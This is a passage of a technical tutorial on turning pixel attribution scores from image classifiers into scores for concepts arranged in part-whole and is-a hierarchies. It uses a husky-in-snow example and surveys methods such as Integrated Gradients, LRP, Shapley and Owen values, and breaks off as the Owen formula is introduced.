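# Aggregating Feature Attributions into Concept Hierarchies for Image Classifiers

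## Attribution scores, concepts and hierarchies

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one number for each class in a fixed list. These numbers are the class scores, or logits. A logit can take any real value, and the softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

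where $y_c$ is the logit of class $c$. If a classifier with only two classes returns 5 for "husky" and 4 for "wolf", the probability of "husky" is about 0.73. That probability also rises when the "wolf" logit falls and the "husky" logit stays where it was, which is one reason why attribution methods commonly explain the logit.

An attribution method takes a classifier, a picture and a chosen class, and gives each input feature or internal unit an attribution score, which measures how much it contributed to the classifier's score for that class. Pixel scores drawn over the picture form an attribution map, or heatmap. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixel scores, too many to read one by one, so researchers combine them under named concepts, such as ear, head, dog and animal, and arrange those concepts in a hierarchy.

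The running example is a photograph of a husky standing in snow, divided into ears, eyes, torso and background. It is based on an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing heatmaps, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

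### Where the scores come from

Researchers usually sort attribution methods into families, but Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) warn in *Explaining by Removing* that methods grouped under the usual labels seldom share a precise mechanism.

Gradient-based methods measure how fast the class score $f$ changes when a pixel changes slightly. The simplest score is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, and it fails where the function has flattened out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$: moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the derivative at 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients repairs this by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image:

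$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to pixel $i$, taken a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the real image. These scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. The price is dependence on the baseline. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly, while a baseline of (1, 0) hands all of it to $x_2$. Grad-CAM, another popular member of the family, works further inside the network. As Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sets it out, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each activation map of a chosen layer, uses the averages as weights in a sum of those maps, and discards negative values. The result is a coarse map, stretched to the size of the photograph, whose values do not in general add up to the class score.

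Relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Under the basic rule of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), each unit $j$ divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

A unit with relevance 8 and two inputs that supplied 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. Each unit passes back all the relevance it receives, so the pixel scores sum to the class score. In practice, engineers add a small constant to the denominator, because it can come close to zero, and apply different rules at different depths. Sarpong and Commey point out that under certain rules an input with no effect on the output can receive relevance. The backward pass also assigns a relevance value to every internal channel, which is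 useful for scoring concepts instead of pixels.

Removal-based methods remove part of an image and record how the classifier's output changes. Covert and colleagues fit 26 methods into this class and describe each by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the effect. Occlusion, for instance, covers one patch at a time and takes the drop in the score as the patch's attribution. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced alongside the husky experiment, cuts the image into super-pixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) and greys out many random combinations of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's responses, counting combinations close to the original photograph more heavily. However, a husky with a grey hole where its torso should be is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop in the score may reflect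 the oddity of the image rather than the loss of the torso.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, settles one of those choices, the summary. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, measured from the output with none present, so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

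The bracket holds the feature's marginal contribution to the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. So the whole expression is the feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival. It is the only way of sharing out $v(N)$ that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set receive equal scores.
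- Dummy player: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two games, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those games.

Suppose that in the husky photograph the ears add 2 to the "husky" score, the eyes add 1, the torso adds nothing and the snowy background subtracts 1, with a bonus of 3 when the ears, eyes and torso are all visible. The full photograph then scores 5. In one third of the orders in which the regions can be added, the ears come after both the eyes and the torso, so they add 5, including the bonus. In the other two thirds they add 2, so their Shapley value is 3. Similarly, the Shapley values are 2 for the eyes, 1 for the torso and −1 for the background, and the four values sum to 5. Occlusion, which removes one region at a time from the full photograph, gives 5, 4, 3 and −1. These sum to 11 because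 removing any of the three animal regions loses the whole bonus, which is therefore counted three times.

Four regions need 16 evaluations of $v$, and the number doubles with each additional feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, so implementations estimate the scores by sampling feature orders or fitting a regression. A variant, the Owen value, adds features group by group. The axioms also don't specify $v$. Someone has to decide what the photograph looks like without its ears, and a different decision produces different scores that satisfy the axioms equally well.

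### What a heatmap leaves unnamed

A heatmap was enough in the husky experiment because the flaw was tied to one part of the picture, and anyone could see what was there. Many cases are harder. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show a heatmap for a bird that a network classified as a Northern Flicker. The relevant pixels lie on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap doesn't show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. They also observe that such maps highlight the head or upper body for almost any bird. Several internal features can respond to the same pixels, and a single map combines all their contributions.

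Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, raise the related difficulty that each heatmap concerns only one picture. If the ears are brighter in one cat's heatmap than in another's, a person has to look through many heatmaps and form an impression of how important ears are to the class "cat". A score for the concept "ears" could be averaged, compared with the score for "whiskers" and tested for significance.

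User studies give some support to the complaint. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that attribution methods helped users find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. One hypothesis Fel offers is that the maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. The snow result fits the finding about simple settings. The problem remains in later work. *CE-FAM* (2025) starts from the observation that users are left to work out what a highlighted region means, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same one.

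### Kinds and parts

Two relations between concepts matter here. They look alike when drawn as trees, but they permit different arithmetic.

An is-a relation links a kind to a more general kind. These relations usually come from WordNet, a lexical database of relations between word meanings. *HINT* (2022) takes its specific-to-general concepts from it. In WordNet, a Siberian husky is a sled dog, a sled dog is a working dog, and a working dog is a dog. "Dog" has two parents, "canine" and "domestic animal", so the structure is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. A wolf is a canine but not a dog, so the snow classifier confuses two classes that share the ancestor "canine" but not "dog". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which uses is-a links to compare explanations, notes that any two concepts share at least the root as an ancestor, and that ancestors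 near the top are often too abstract to be informative.

A part-whole relation links a part to the object it belongs to, such as an ear to a head or a head to a dog. Datasets with annotated object parts record this relation as outlines, with the ear's pixels inside the head's and the head's inside the dog's. *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (2022) treats the parsing of an image into parts separately from the organisation of classes by meaning.

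Hierarchies of parts and hierarchies of kinds should be kept separate because only parts divide a whole. With the Shapley values above, if ears and eyes stand for the head, the head receives 3 + 2 = 5, the dog 5 + 1 = 6, and the photograph 6 − 1 = 5. Each region's score is counted once. "Husky" and "dog", however, describe the same pixels, and no part of the picture is dog but not husky, so adding their scores would count the animal twice. Moving from "husky" to "dog" changes which output needs explaining, but the evidence is still in the same pixels.

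Even for parts, adding scores is safe only when the scores belong to separate regions. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that scores concepts inside a network, gives "car" and "wheel" as an example of concepts whose scores should not be summed. Both may respond to the same pixels, so their scores do not decompose the prediction.

### Concept directions

To score a concept inside a network, one first has to find it there. Each layer of the network turns a photograph into a list of $m$ activations, which is a point in $m$-dimensional space. Kim and colleagues collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures as counterexamples. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The boundary is a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the concept direction is the vector perpendicular to it that points toward the striped examples. Kim and colleagues call this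 vector a concept activation vector.

Suppose there are only two activations and the concept's direction is the unit vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph with activations (5, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 onto $v$, and one with activations (1, 1) has a projection of 1.4, so the concept is more strongly present in the first. Kim and colleagues measure whether the classifier uses the concept by taking the derivative of the class score along $v$, which is the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of the score. If that gradient is (4, −3), the derivative is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so a small step along $v$ leaves the class score unchanged even though the network detects the concept.

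Such directions need checking, because random pictures also yield a vector. Kim and colleagues retrain each direction, typically 500 times against different random counterexamples, and keep it only if the results are consistent. Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to give vectors that are far from perpendicular, so the vectors for "husky" and "dog" are likely to overlap too. Other methods learn directions without labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

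### Faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. It can be persuasive without being faithful. For example, a heatmap that outlines the husky in a photo agrees with human judgement, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the snow around the dog.

Outside artificial settings, researchers don't know the true attribution, so they rely on tests instead. Ribeiro and colleagues built simple text classifiers that used at most ten known features per prediction and found that LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them on average. For ordinary image networks, researchers commonly use deletion or insertion tests, which remove or add features in order of their scores and track the output, though these tests also have weaknesses. Another test, infidelity, perturbs the input and compares the change predicted by the scores with the actual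 change. In the husky example, the Shapley value predicts a drop of 3 when the ears are removed from the full photograph, but the actual drop is 5. Occlusion predicts that drop exactly but misses the total by 6. Which method is more faithful depends on the test, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless the test is stated.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under a change that should not matter. A method that returned the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable and worthless, so stability is worth having only together with faithfulness. It also has to be stability against something in particular:

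- A new random seed. LIME samples its greyed-out images and most Shapley estimators sample orders or subsets, so two runs on the same photograph differ. For sampled orders the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of samples.
- A small change to the image, such as faint noise. The usual measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores over all images within a set distance of the original.
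- A retrained model. Two training runs can reach similar accuracy by different routes, and if the second network relies on the torso where the first relied on the ears, a faithful explanation ought to change.
- A different segmentation. If the software merges ears and eyes into one region, "head", and the Shapley calculation runs again on three regions, the torso's score rises from 1 to 1.5. Neither the photograph nor the classifier has changed.

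The retraining case is the hardest to interpret. Sarpong and Commey describe a check by Adebayo and colleagues that goes further, replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. The explanation should then change, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, looked much the same. They were stable because they depended little on what the model had learned.

### Three places to group

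Grouping can happen at the input, at the output, or among the network's internal directions between them. At the input, grouping follows a part-whole hierarchy, in which ears and eyes form a head, and a head and torso form a dog. The group score may be a sum of finished pixel scores, or the method may treat the region as one unit from the start. At the output, grouping follows an is-a hierarchy, in which "husky" and the other breeds form the superclass "dog", and the method explains their combined output over the same pixels. Among the internal directions, a concept need not coincide with any region or class. For example, "fur" covers most of the husky, shares its pixels with "ear" and "torso", and contributes to the scores of many animals besides dogs.

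## Adding pixel scores up a tree of labelled regions

The simplest way to get from a heatmap to scores for ears, heads and dogs is to add up pixel scores. An attribution method such as Integrated Gradients gives every pixel $p$ a score $a(p)$. A segmentation model or a person then supplies a mask for each concept at the bottom of the tree, with $m_k(p) = 1$ where pixel $p$ belongs to concept $k$ and 0 elsewhere. We pool the scores inside each mask into one number, then pass those numbers up to the parent nodes, here the head and then the dog. This needs only one heatmap, whereas *HOLMES* (2024) and other methods that mask parts of the image have to run the classifier again for every part.

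Three formulas for pooling are common:

$$S_k = \sum_p m_k(p)\,a(p), \qquad T_k = \sum_p m_k(p)\,|a(p)|, \qquad \bar a_k = \frac{S_k}{A_k}$$

$S_k$ is the signed sum, $T_k$ the absolute sum and $\bar a_k$ the area-normalised mean, where $A_k = \sum_p m_k(p)$ is the number of pixels in the mask. If a parent's children don't overlap and together cover it, their sums add up to the parent's. The parent's mean is its total score divided by its total area, not the sum of its children's means.

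### Sums and means on the husky

Take a small version of the husky photograph, with 4,020 pixels and an invented heatmap in which the snow counts in favour of "husky".

| Region | Pixels | Signed sum | Rank by sum | Mean per pixel | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3,000 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| Torso | 900 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.0003 | 3 |
| Ears | 100 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.0020 | 2 |
| Eyes | 20 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.0050 | 1 |

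On the same heatmap, ranking regions by sum puts snow first and eyes last, while ranking them by mean reverses the order. The sum measures how much of the class score the method assigns to the whole region, so it is the relevant quantity for someone who suspects that the classifier relies on snow. The mean measures how concentrated the attribution is, which is more useful for finding small details.

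A large region can get a high sum from thousands of tiny scores, and the sum also depends on how finely the tree divides the image. If the snow in front of the dog and the snow behind it had separate labels, with a sum of 0.15 each, the torso would rank first and both patches of snow would rank below the ears. The mean changes with the size of the object in the frame. In a close-up where the eyes cover 80 pixels and still contribute 0.10, their mean drops from 0.005 to 0.00125, although their share of the evidence is the same.

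One level up, the head scores 0.30, the same as the snow. At the next level, the dog scores 0.57, which is higher than the snow. The dog's mean score is also higher, at 0.57/1,020 ≈ 0.00056 per pixel. (Averaging the means of the ears, eyes and torso would give 0.0024, more than four times the correct value, because 20 eye pixels would count as much as 900 torso pixels.) The claim that "the classifier relied mostly on the snow" therefore holds only at the leaves, so anyone reporting pooled scores has to state the level.

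### Positive and negative pixels in one mask

Suppose the torso's 0.27 consists of +0.60 from the thick fur on its back and −0.33 from its legs, which the classifier associates with wolves. The signed sum hides these opposing contributions. The absolute sum is 0.93, which moves the torso from second place to first. If the legs had contributed −0.60, the signed sum would have been zero, the same as for a region the classifier ignores. Scores can also cancel between sibling regions, so the risk of cancellation grows towards the root.

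Summing absolute values avoids cancellation, but it discards the direction of the evidence, and noise that alternates between positive and negative no longer averages out. A simple compromise is to carry separate positive and negative totals up the tree. For the dog, these are +0.90 and −0.33, which still add to 0.57. For a different purpose, *Probing the Probes* (2025) splits the score of a concept direction into contributions from each image position, discards the negative ones, and reports what fraction of the remainder lies inside the concept's mask. Applied to the husky's class scores, that rule would give the torso 0.60/1.20, or half of all positive attribution.

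The order of averaging and taking the absolute value also matters. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average the signed scores in a segment and then take the absolute value. Positive and negative scores still cancel, which they want because it ranks segments with a consistent sign above noisy ones. However, a segment whose scores count consistently against the class ranks as high as one whose scores count equally strongly for it.

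In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) provide some measurements of how useful the sign of a pixel score is. They rendered 50 artificial bird species from exchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. They trained networks on both complete birds and birds with missing parts, so that images with a part deleted at test time would not be unfamiliar. Each part's score was the sum of the pixel scores inside its mask, which was slightly enlarged to include the edges. One test correlated the ranking of the parts with the drop in the class score when each part was removed. Another checked whether explanations for two different classes gave more credit to the parts belonging to each class, where guessing would score 0.5. The table gives their results for Integrated Gradients, with the first test converted from their 0-to-1 scale back to an ordinary rank correlation.

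| Network | Correlation, signed | Correlation, absolute | Class test, signed | Class test, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Signed scores were clearly better at telling classes apart. For ranking the parts, the choice made little difference on VGG16 and ViT-B/16, where the gaps were about the size of those Hesse and colleagues found between two training runs of the same network. The correlations were low, with a maximum of 0.58 across all 24 combinations of network and explanation method, so part totals were a poor guide to which part most affected the network's output.

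### Overlaps, double parents and gaps

The arithmetic so far assumes that every pixel belongs to exactly one leaf of the tree and that every node has one parent. Real masks and hierarchies often break both assumptions.

If someone adds a "fur" mask that covers the husky's ears and torso, fur scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. Listing fur beside ears, eyes and torso under "dog" then counts the ear and torso pixels twice, so the dog scores 1.04 although its pixels total only 0.57. Computing the parent's score from the union of its children's masks fixes this by counting each pixel once. Assigning every pixel to a single class also works, but then the ear pixels can't count toward both fur and ears.

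Merging similar masks is riskier because it can remove a level of the hierarchy. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) discards very small and very large masks and merges those whose overlap (shared area divided by combined area) exceeds a threshold. This is reasonable for a flat list of segments, but in the husky tree the ears fill 100 of the head's 120 pixels, an overlap of 0.83, so a threshold of 0.8 would merge the ears with the head.

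Soft masks raise a similar problem. Elisha and colleagues multiply the relevance that LRP assigns to each position by how strongly a concept is present there. If a pixel is 0.9 "ear" and 0.8 "fur", the two scores together count its relevance 1.7 times. Dividing both weights by 1.7 would restore the total, but the score for "ear" would then depend on whether the set of concepts includes "fur".

A label with two parents can be counted twice where the parents' branches meet again. In WordNet, "dog" has the parents "canine" and "domestic animal", which both lead up to "animal". Adding the dog's score of 0.57 along both branches gives "animal" 1.14 from one dog. Giving each parent half keeps the total right but leaves "canine" with 0.285, which reflects the structure of WordNet more than the photograph. It is safer to list each node's pixels once and pool their scores, so that "canine", "domestic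 animal" and "animal" all score 0.57.

Gaps between masks matter most at the edges of objects. Hinns and Martens found that heatmap values tend to be highest on segment borders, while segmentation masks often stop short of them, so they padded each mask by two pixels. If a tight mask misses a rim of the husky's ears scoring 0.05, the ears' score falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and the 0.05 goes either to the snow or to no concept. Padding recovers it but makes neighbouring masks overlap. An "unlabelled" leaf at least shows how much attribution the labels don't cover.

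A label may also be missing from some photographs in a set, because the part is out of view or the segmenter missed it. Hinns and Martens define two ways of averaging. Relative aggregation averages only over the photographs where the label appears, and absolute aggregation counts the others as zero. If a segmenter finds ears in 60 of 100 photographs, with an average score of 0.002 in those 60, the relative score is 0.002 and the absolute score is 0.0012. Absolute aggregation ranks parts higher just because they are easy to detect, while relative aggregation can rank a part first even if it was found in only three photographs.

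### When the totals match the model's output

In the husky example the four leaves sum to 0.87. Whether that number has any meaning for the classifier depends on four conditions:

- The pixel scores are complete, as they are with Integrated Gradients and basic LRP but not, in general, with Grad-CAM.
- Every pixel belongs to exactly one leaf, counting "unlabelled" as a leaf.
- The pooling uses signed sums. Absolute sums, means and ranks all break the link.
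- No pixel reaches the same ancestor twice.

If all four conditions hold and the heatmap comes from Integrated Gradients, the region scores at every level of the tree add up to exactly 0.87, the difference between the classifier's scores for the photograph and the baseline. Erasing the dog would not necessarily lower the score by 0.57. Errors in the heatmap also carry over into the sums, because pooling adds the pixel scores without running the classifier again.

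Scores taken from inside the network are harder to assign to a region. In a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them, the representation at the ear's position soon contains information from the rest of the picture. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested this on existing classifiers that explain their decisions through parts. When they painted over a part with the image's mean colour, that part still received 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence. The evidence must have come from elsewhere, so adding it to the total for "ear" would mislabel it.

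Their alternative, IsoPartFormer, builds the sum into the classifier. It finds six coarse parts, divided into 16 sub-parts, without using part labels, and encodes each coarse part using only its own patches. It also encodes each of the 15 pairs of parts together. The score of class $c$ is then

$$z_c = \sum_{k} z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{u<v} z_c^{(uv)}$$

with one term for each part and one for each pair. When the researchers masked a part, the model retained 3 per cent of its evidence, which came from the flat colour itself. The rank correlation between a part's score and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing methods. The pair terms show what an ordinary tree of pixel sums leaves out: evidence that the head and torso provide only in combination belongs to neither, and the lowest node that can hold it is "dog". All this requires a purpose-built classifier,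 so it can't explain a network that is already in use.

### Area-normalised scores in use

Published systems mostly correct for area in some way. *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2021) introduced an early one, the concept influence measure, for networks that guess where a photograph was taken. It takes the 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution, finds the share that falls inside a concept's mask, and divides by the share of the image that the mask covers. If 300 of the top 1,000 pixels lie on a tower that fills a fifth of the picture, the score is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The tower would score about 1 if the top pixels were scattered at random.

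Theiner and colleagues applied it to a validation set of 25,600 photographs, using Integrated Gradients and a segmenter with 150 labels. For photographs that the network placed within 25 km of the right spot, the median score was 1.51 for towers, 1.13 for buildings, 0.11 for grass and 0.07 for roads. Roads look much alike everywhere, so their low score makes sense, but the sky's score of 1.29 was a surprise. The researchers suspected that the important pixels lay along the skyline, and enlarged the masks by three pixels to check. The score rose by 0.44 for mountains and 0.34 for towers, which supports their explanation, although the sky's score also rose, by 0.16. The skyline belongs to both the sky and the object against it, so no choice of mask can settle which concept should get the credit.

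Counting top pixels limits the effect of a few extreme values, but it gives the most important pixel the same weight as the thousandth. The measure also excludes any concept that covers less than 5 per cent of the image, because dividing by a tiny area gives erratic results. In the husky photograph, that rule would remove the ears (2.5 per cent) and the eyes (0.5 per cent), the two regions ranked highest by mean.

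Hinns and Martens keep small regions and use ranks to make images comparable. For 100 photographs of chihuahuas, they prompted a segmenter for twelve parts, chosen by editing a list suggested by ChatGPT. The eyes ranked first, followed by other facial features. The ranking uses means, which favour small regions with concentrated attribution, so it doesn't establish that the eyes contributed most in total.

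Their watermark experiment is more convincing because they controlled the flaw. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras after stamping a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. With watermarks on 15 per cent of the zebras, the watermark already stood out in the pooled rankings. At 25 per cent, accuracy on watermarked and clean test sets still differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so a check of accuracy alone could easily have missed the problem. Pooling by name helped because the watermark moved from corner to corner, and an average over pixel positions would have spread its score across the corners. However, the segmenter labelled watermarks only because the researchers had put "watermark" on its list.

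Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, use concept means to compare two images with each other. Developers test driving software on simulated roads, and Safaei and colleagues wanted to know whether the software relies on the same things there as on real ones. They alter an image gradually until the system's output moves towards a target, with penalties for large and ragged changes, and take the absolute size of each pixel's change as its score. A segmenter assigns one of 19 street-scene labels to each pixel, and both maps shrink to a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The importance of concept $k$ is

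$$c_k = \frac{B_k}{\max(1, A_k)}$$

where $B_k$ is the total score in the concept's cells and $A_k$ the number of those cells. The C-DFF distance between a real image and its simulated twin is the mean squared difference between their 19 values.

The researchers used 2,126 matched pairs to compare a steering network with two functions of a road-perception network, finding the drivable area and finding lane lines. For steering, terrain (+0.0097) and walls (+0.0094) became more important in simulation, while traffic signs (−0.0090) became less important. Buildings became less important for both perception functions. A developer can act on a list of these changes more easily than on two different heatmaps.

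The steering figures should be treated cautiously because, in a check on 50 simulated images, the steering optimisation typically stopped 0.40 short of its target, against a tolerance of 0.08. The two perception functions came within 0.01. The $\max(1, A_k)$ in the formula prevents division by zero, but it also gives an absent concept a score of zero, the same as one that is present but irrelevant. If the segmenter misses a truck in the simulated image, the truck appears to have lost importance. Safaei and colleagues tested for labelling errors by replacing the segmenter's labels with the simulator's true ones, which changed the average lane-line distance from 2.28 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.52 × 10⁻⁵. The same test would have been just as useful on the real images, but they had no true labels for those.

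### Relevance summed over matched concepts

Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, avoid overlapping masks by letting the classifier do the assigning. Their model, CAVE, represents each class as a "neural object volume", a cuboid with feature vectors on its surface, and clusters those vectors into a small set of concepts. For a new photograph, each position in the network's feature map is matched with the single most similar concept. A class's score is the sum of the similarities at the positions matched to its concepts. To explain a prediction, Pham and colleagues run a version of LRP, adapted so that relevance is neither lost nor created on the way back, and add up the relevance $R(i)$ of all positions $i$ matched to concept $h$:

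$$R_h = \sum_{i:\,\text{match}(i)=h} R(i)$$

Because each position has at most one concept, the concepts for a bicycle's front and back wheels can be grouped under "wheels" and their relevance scores added. This works only within a single photograph. To rank concepts over the whole training set, Pham and colleagues take the 90th percentile of each concept's relevance scores, and adding two concepts' percentiles doesn't generally give the percentile of their combined score. If the front wheel scores 1 in half the photographs and 0 in the rest, and the back wheel does the opposite, each has a 90th percentile of 1. Their combined score is 1 in every photograph, so its 90th percentile is also 1, rather than 2.

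The published tests measure how well CAVE's concepts match labelled object parts. CAVE had the best average overlap of the ten models compared, but it scored only 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next best scored 0.149. Five competitors did better on purity, which measures whether a concept covers only one labelled part. Pham and colleagues reply that a good "wheel" concept scores lower if the annotators drew the rim and tyre separately. That is fair, but it also means that a person would have to look at each concept to decide where it belongs in a hierarchy of named parts. Training also requires the pose of the object in every picture.

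### Region trees without labels

*Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) presents xAiTrees, a framework that builds a tree of regions without labels. It merges neighbouring pixels into regions and those regions into larger ones, guided by either the edges visible in the photograph or a pixel attribution map. It then hides each sufficiently large region in turn and records how the classifier's output changes. These scores don't add up from child to parent, because hiding a whole head isn't equivalent to hiding its parts one at a time.

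A tree contains too many regions to display, so the framework finds persistent peaks in their scores. Suppose the score is 9 for hiding the eyes, 8 for hiding the ears and 3 for hiding the head, which contains both. As a threshold falls from 9, the ears appear as a separate peak at 8 and merge with the eyes at 3, when the head connects them. The ears therefore have a persistence of 5. The framework then adds persistence values from the root down to the leaves, the opposite direction from pooling. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues explain why with a photograph of a dog and its owner. Eyes may matter to the classifier, but only the dog's should stand out, which they do once they inherit the importance of the dog's face. Each region's final score therefore already includes those of the larger regions around it, so adding the scores up again would count the face several times.

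In one test, the researchers hid the highest-scoring regions in pictures of cats and dogs. The best version of xAiTrees changed the prediction of a VGG-16 network in 63 per cent of cases, and none of the four comparison methods exceeded 7 per cent. This gap overstates the advantage of xAiTrees, because the methods did not hide equal areas. Per hidden pixel, xAiTrees lowered the class output by 0.00086 on average, against 0.0046 for plain occlusion, which suggests that xAiTrees hid far more of the picture. When the researchers instead kept only the selected regions and hid everything else, the prediction changed in 4 per cent of cases with xAiTrees and 16 per cent with LIME.

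Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also trained three networks on biased data, such as images where cats always appeared on cushions, and showed explanations to 34 volunteers. With a tree built from image edges, 19, 47 and 36 per cent of volunteers named the three biases respectively, compared with 0, 0 and 12 per cent with Grad-CAM. When Integrated Gradients guided the merging, the figures were 0, 27 and 39 per cent. Even with these trees, fewer than half the volunteers named any one bias. They saw highlighted regions without labels and had to work out whether a patch was cushion, cat or background.

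## Assigning credit to groups directly with Owen values

xAiTrees hides each region once, with the rest of the photograph in view. A more thorough approach adds and removes the region in many combinations with the others, as the Shapley value does for single features. All the region's pixels appear and disappear together, so the region acts as one player and gets one group score. This score generally differs from the sum of its pixels' Shapley values, so it isn't just a faster route to the pooled totals of the previous section.

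### Two dog parts and some snow

Suppose a photograph has three features: two parts of a dog, a and b, and some snow, c. A badly trained classifier returns 1 when the snow and at least one dog part are present, and 0 otherwise. If we add the features one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them raises the output from 0 to 1, and we assign the credit for that order to that feature.

| Order of arrival | Feature that raises the output | Do the dog parts arrive together? |
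|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | snow | yes |
| b, a, c | snow | yes |
| a, c, b | snow | no |
| b, c, a | snow | no |
| c, a, b | part a | yes |
| c, b, a | part b | yes |

The snow is credited in four of the six orders, and each dog part is credited in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the snow and 1/6 for each dog part, for a dog total of 1/3.

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. Grouping a and b as "dog" rules out the two orders in which the snow comes between them. In the remaining four, the snow gets the credit twice and each part gets it once. The Owen values are therefore 1/2 for the snow and 1/4 for each part, so the dog's total rises to 1/2.

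Treating the dog as a single unit gives the same total, because the dog and the snow each complete the pair in one of two possible orders. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, explain that the Owen values within a group always sum to that group's Shapley value in the "quotient game", whose players are whole groups. Someone who only wants the dog's total can therefore run an ordinary Shapley calculation on the groups. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, do this for models of tabular data such as car insurance records.

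Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum of the individual features' attributions, which takes longer to compute and is not a Shapley value of the game between groups. The sum is still suitable for questions about the parts of a group. The choice depends on whether the attribution should account for images in which only part of a group is present, such as half a dog.

A stronger objection to the sum is that it depends on how finely we divide the dog. If the dog had ten parts, any one of which sufficed alongside the snow, the snow would get the credit in every order except those where it came first. The snow would score 10/11 and the dog 1/11. If the classifier needed all ten parts, the dog would score 10/11. Treated as a single unit, the dog scores 1/2 in both cases.

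Grouping regions can lower their total score as well as raise it. In the four-region husky example, merging the ears and eyes into a head lowers their total from 5 to 4.5 and raises the torso's score from 1 to 1.5, because the bonus when the ears, eyes and torso all appear together is then split two ways instead of three.

The two totals always agree when no such joint effect involves features from more than one group. Jullum and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee this: the model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and features in different groups must be statistically independent. Independence matters because their method estimates missing features from the ones that are present, so it isn't required for image methods that always paint missing regions the same grey. Image classifiers rarely meet the first condition, since they combine evidence from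 different parts of a picture.

### The formula for one level and for several

Let $m$ be the number of groups, and let feature $i$ belong to group $G_h$, which has $g$ members. The Owen value of $i$ is

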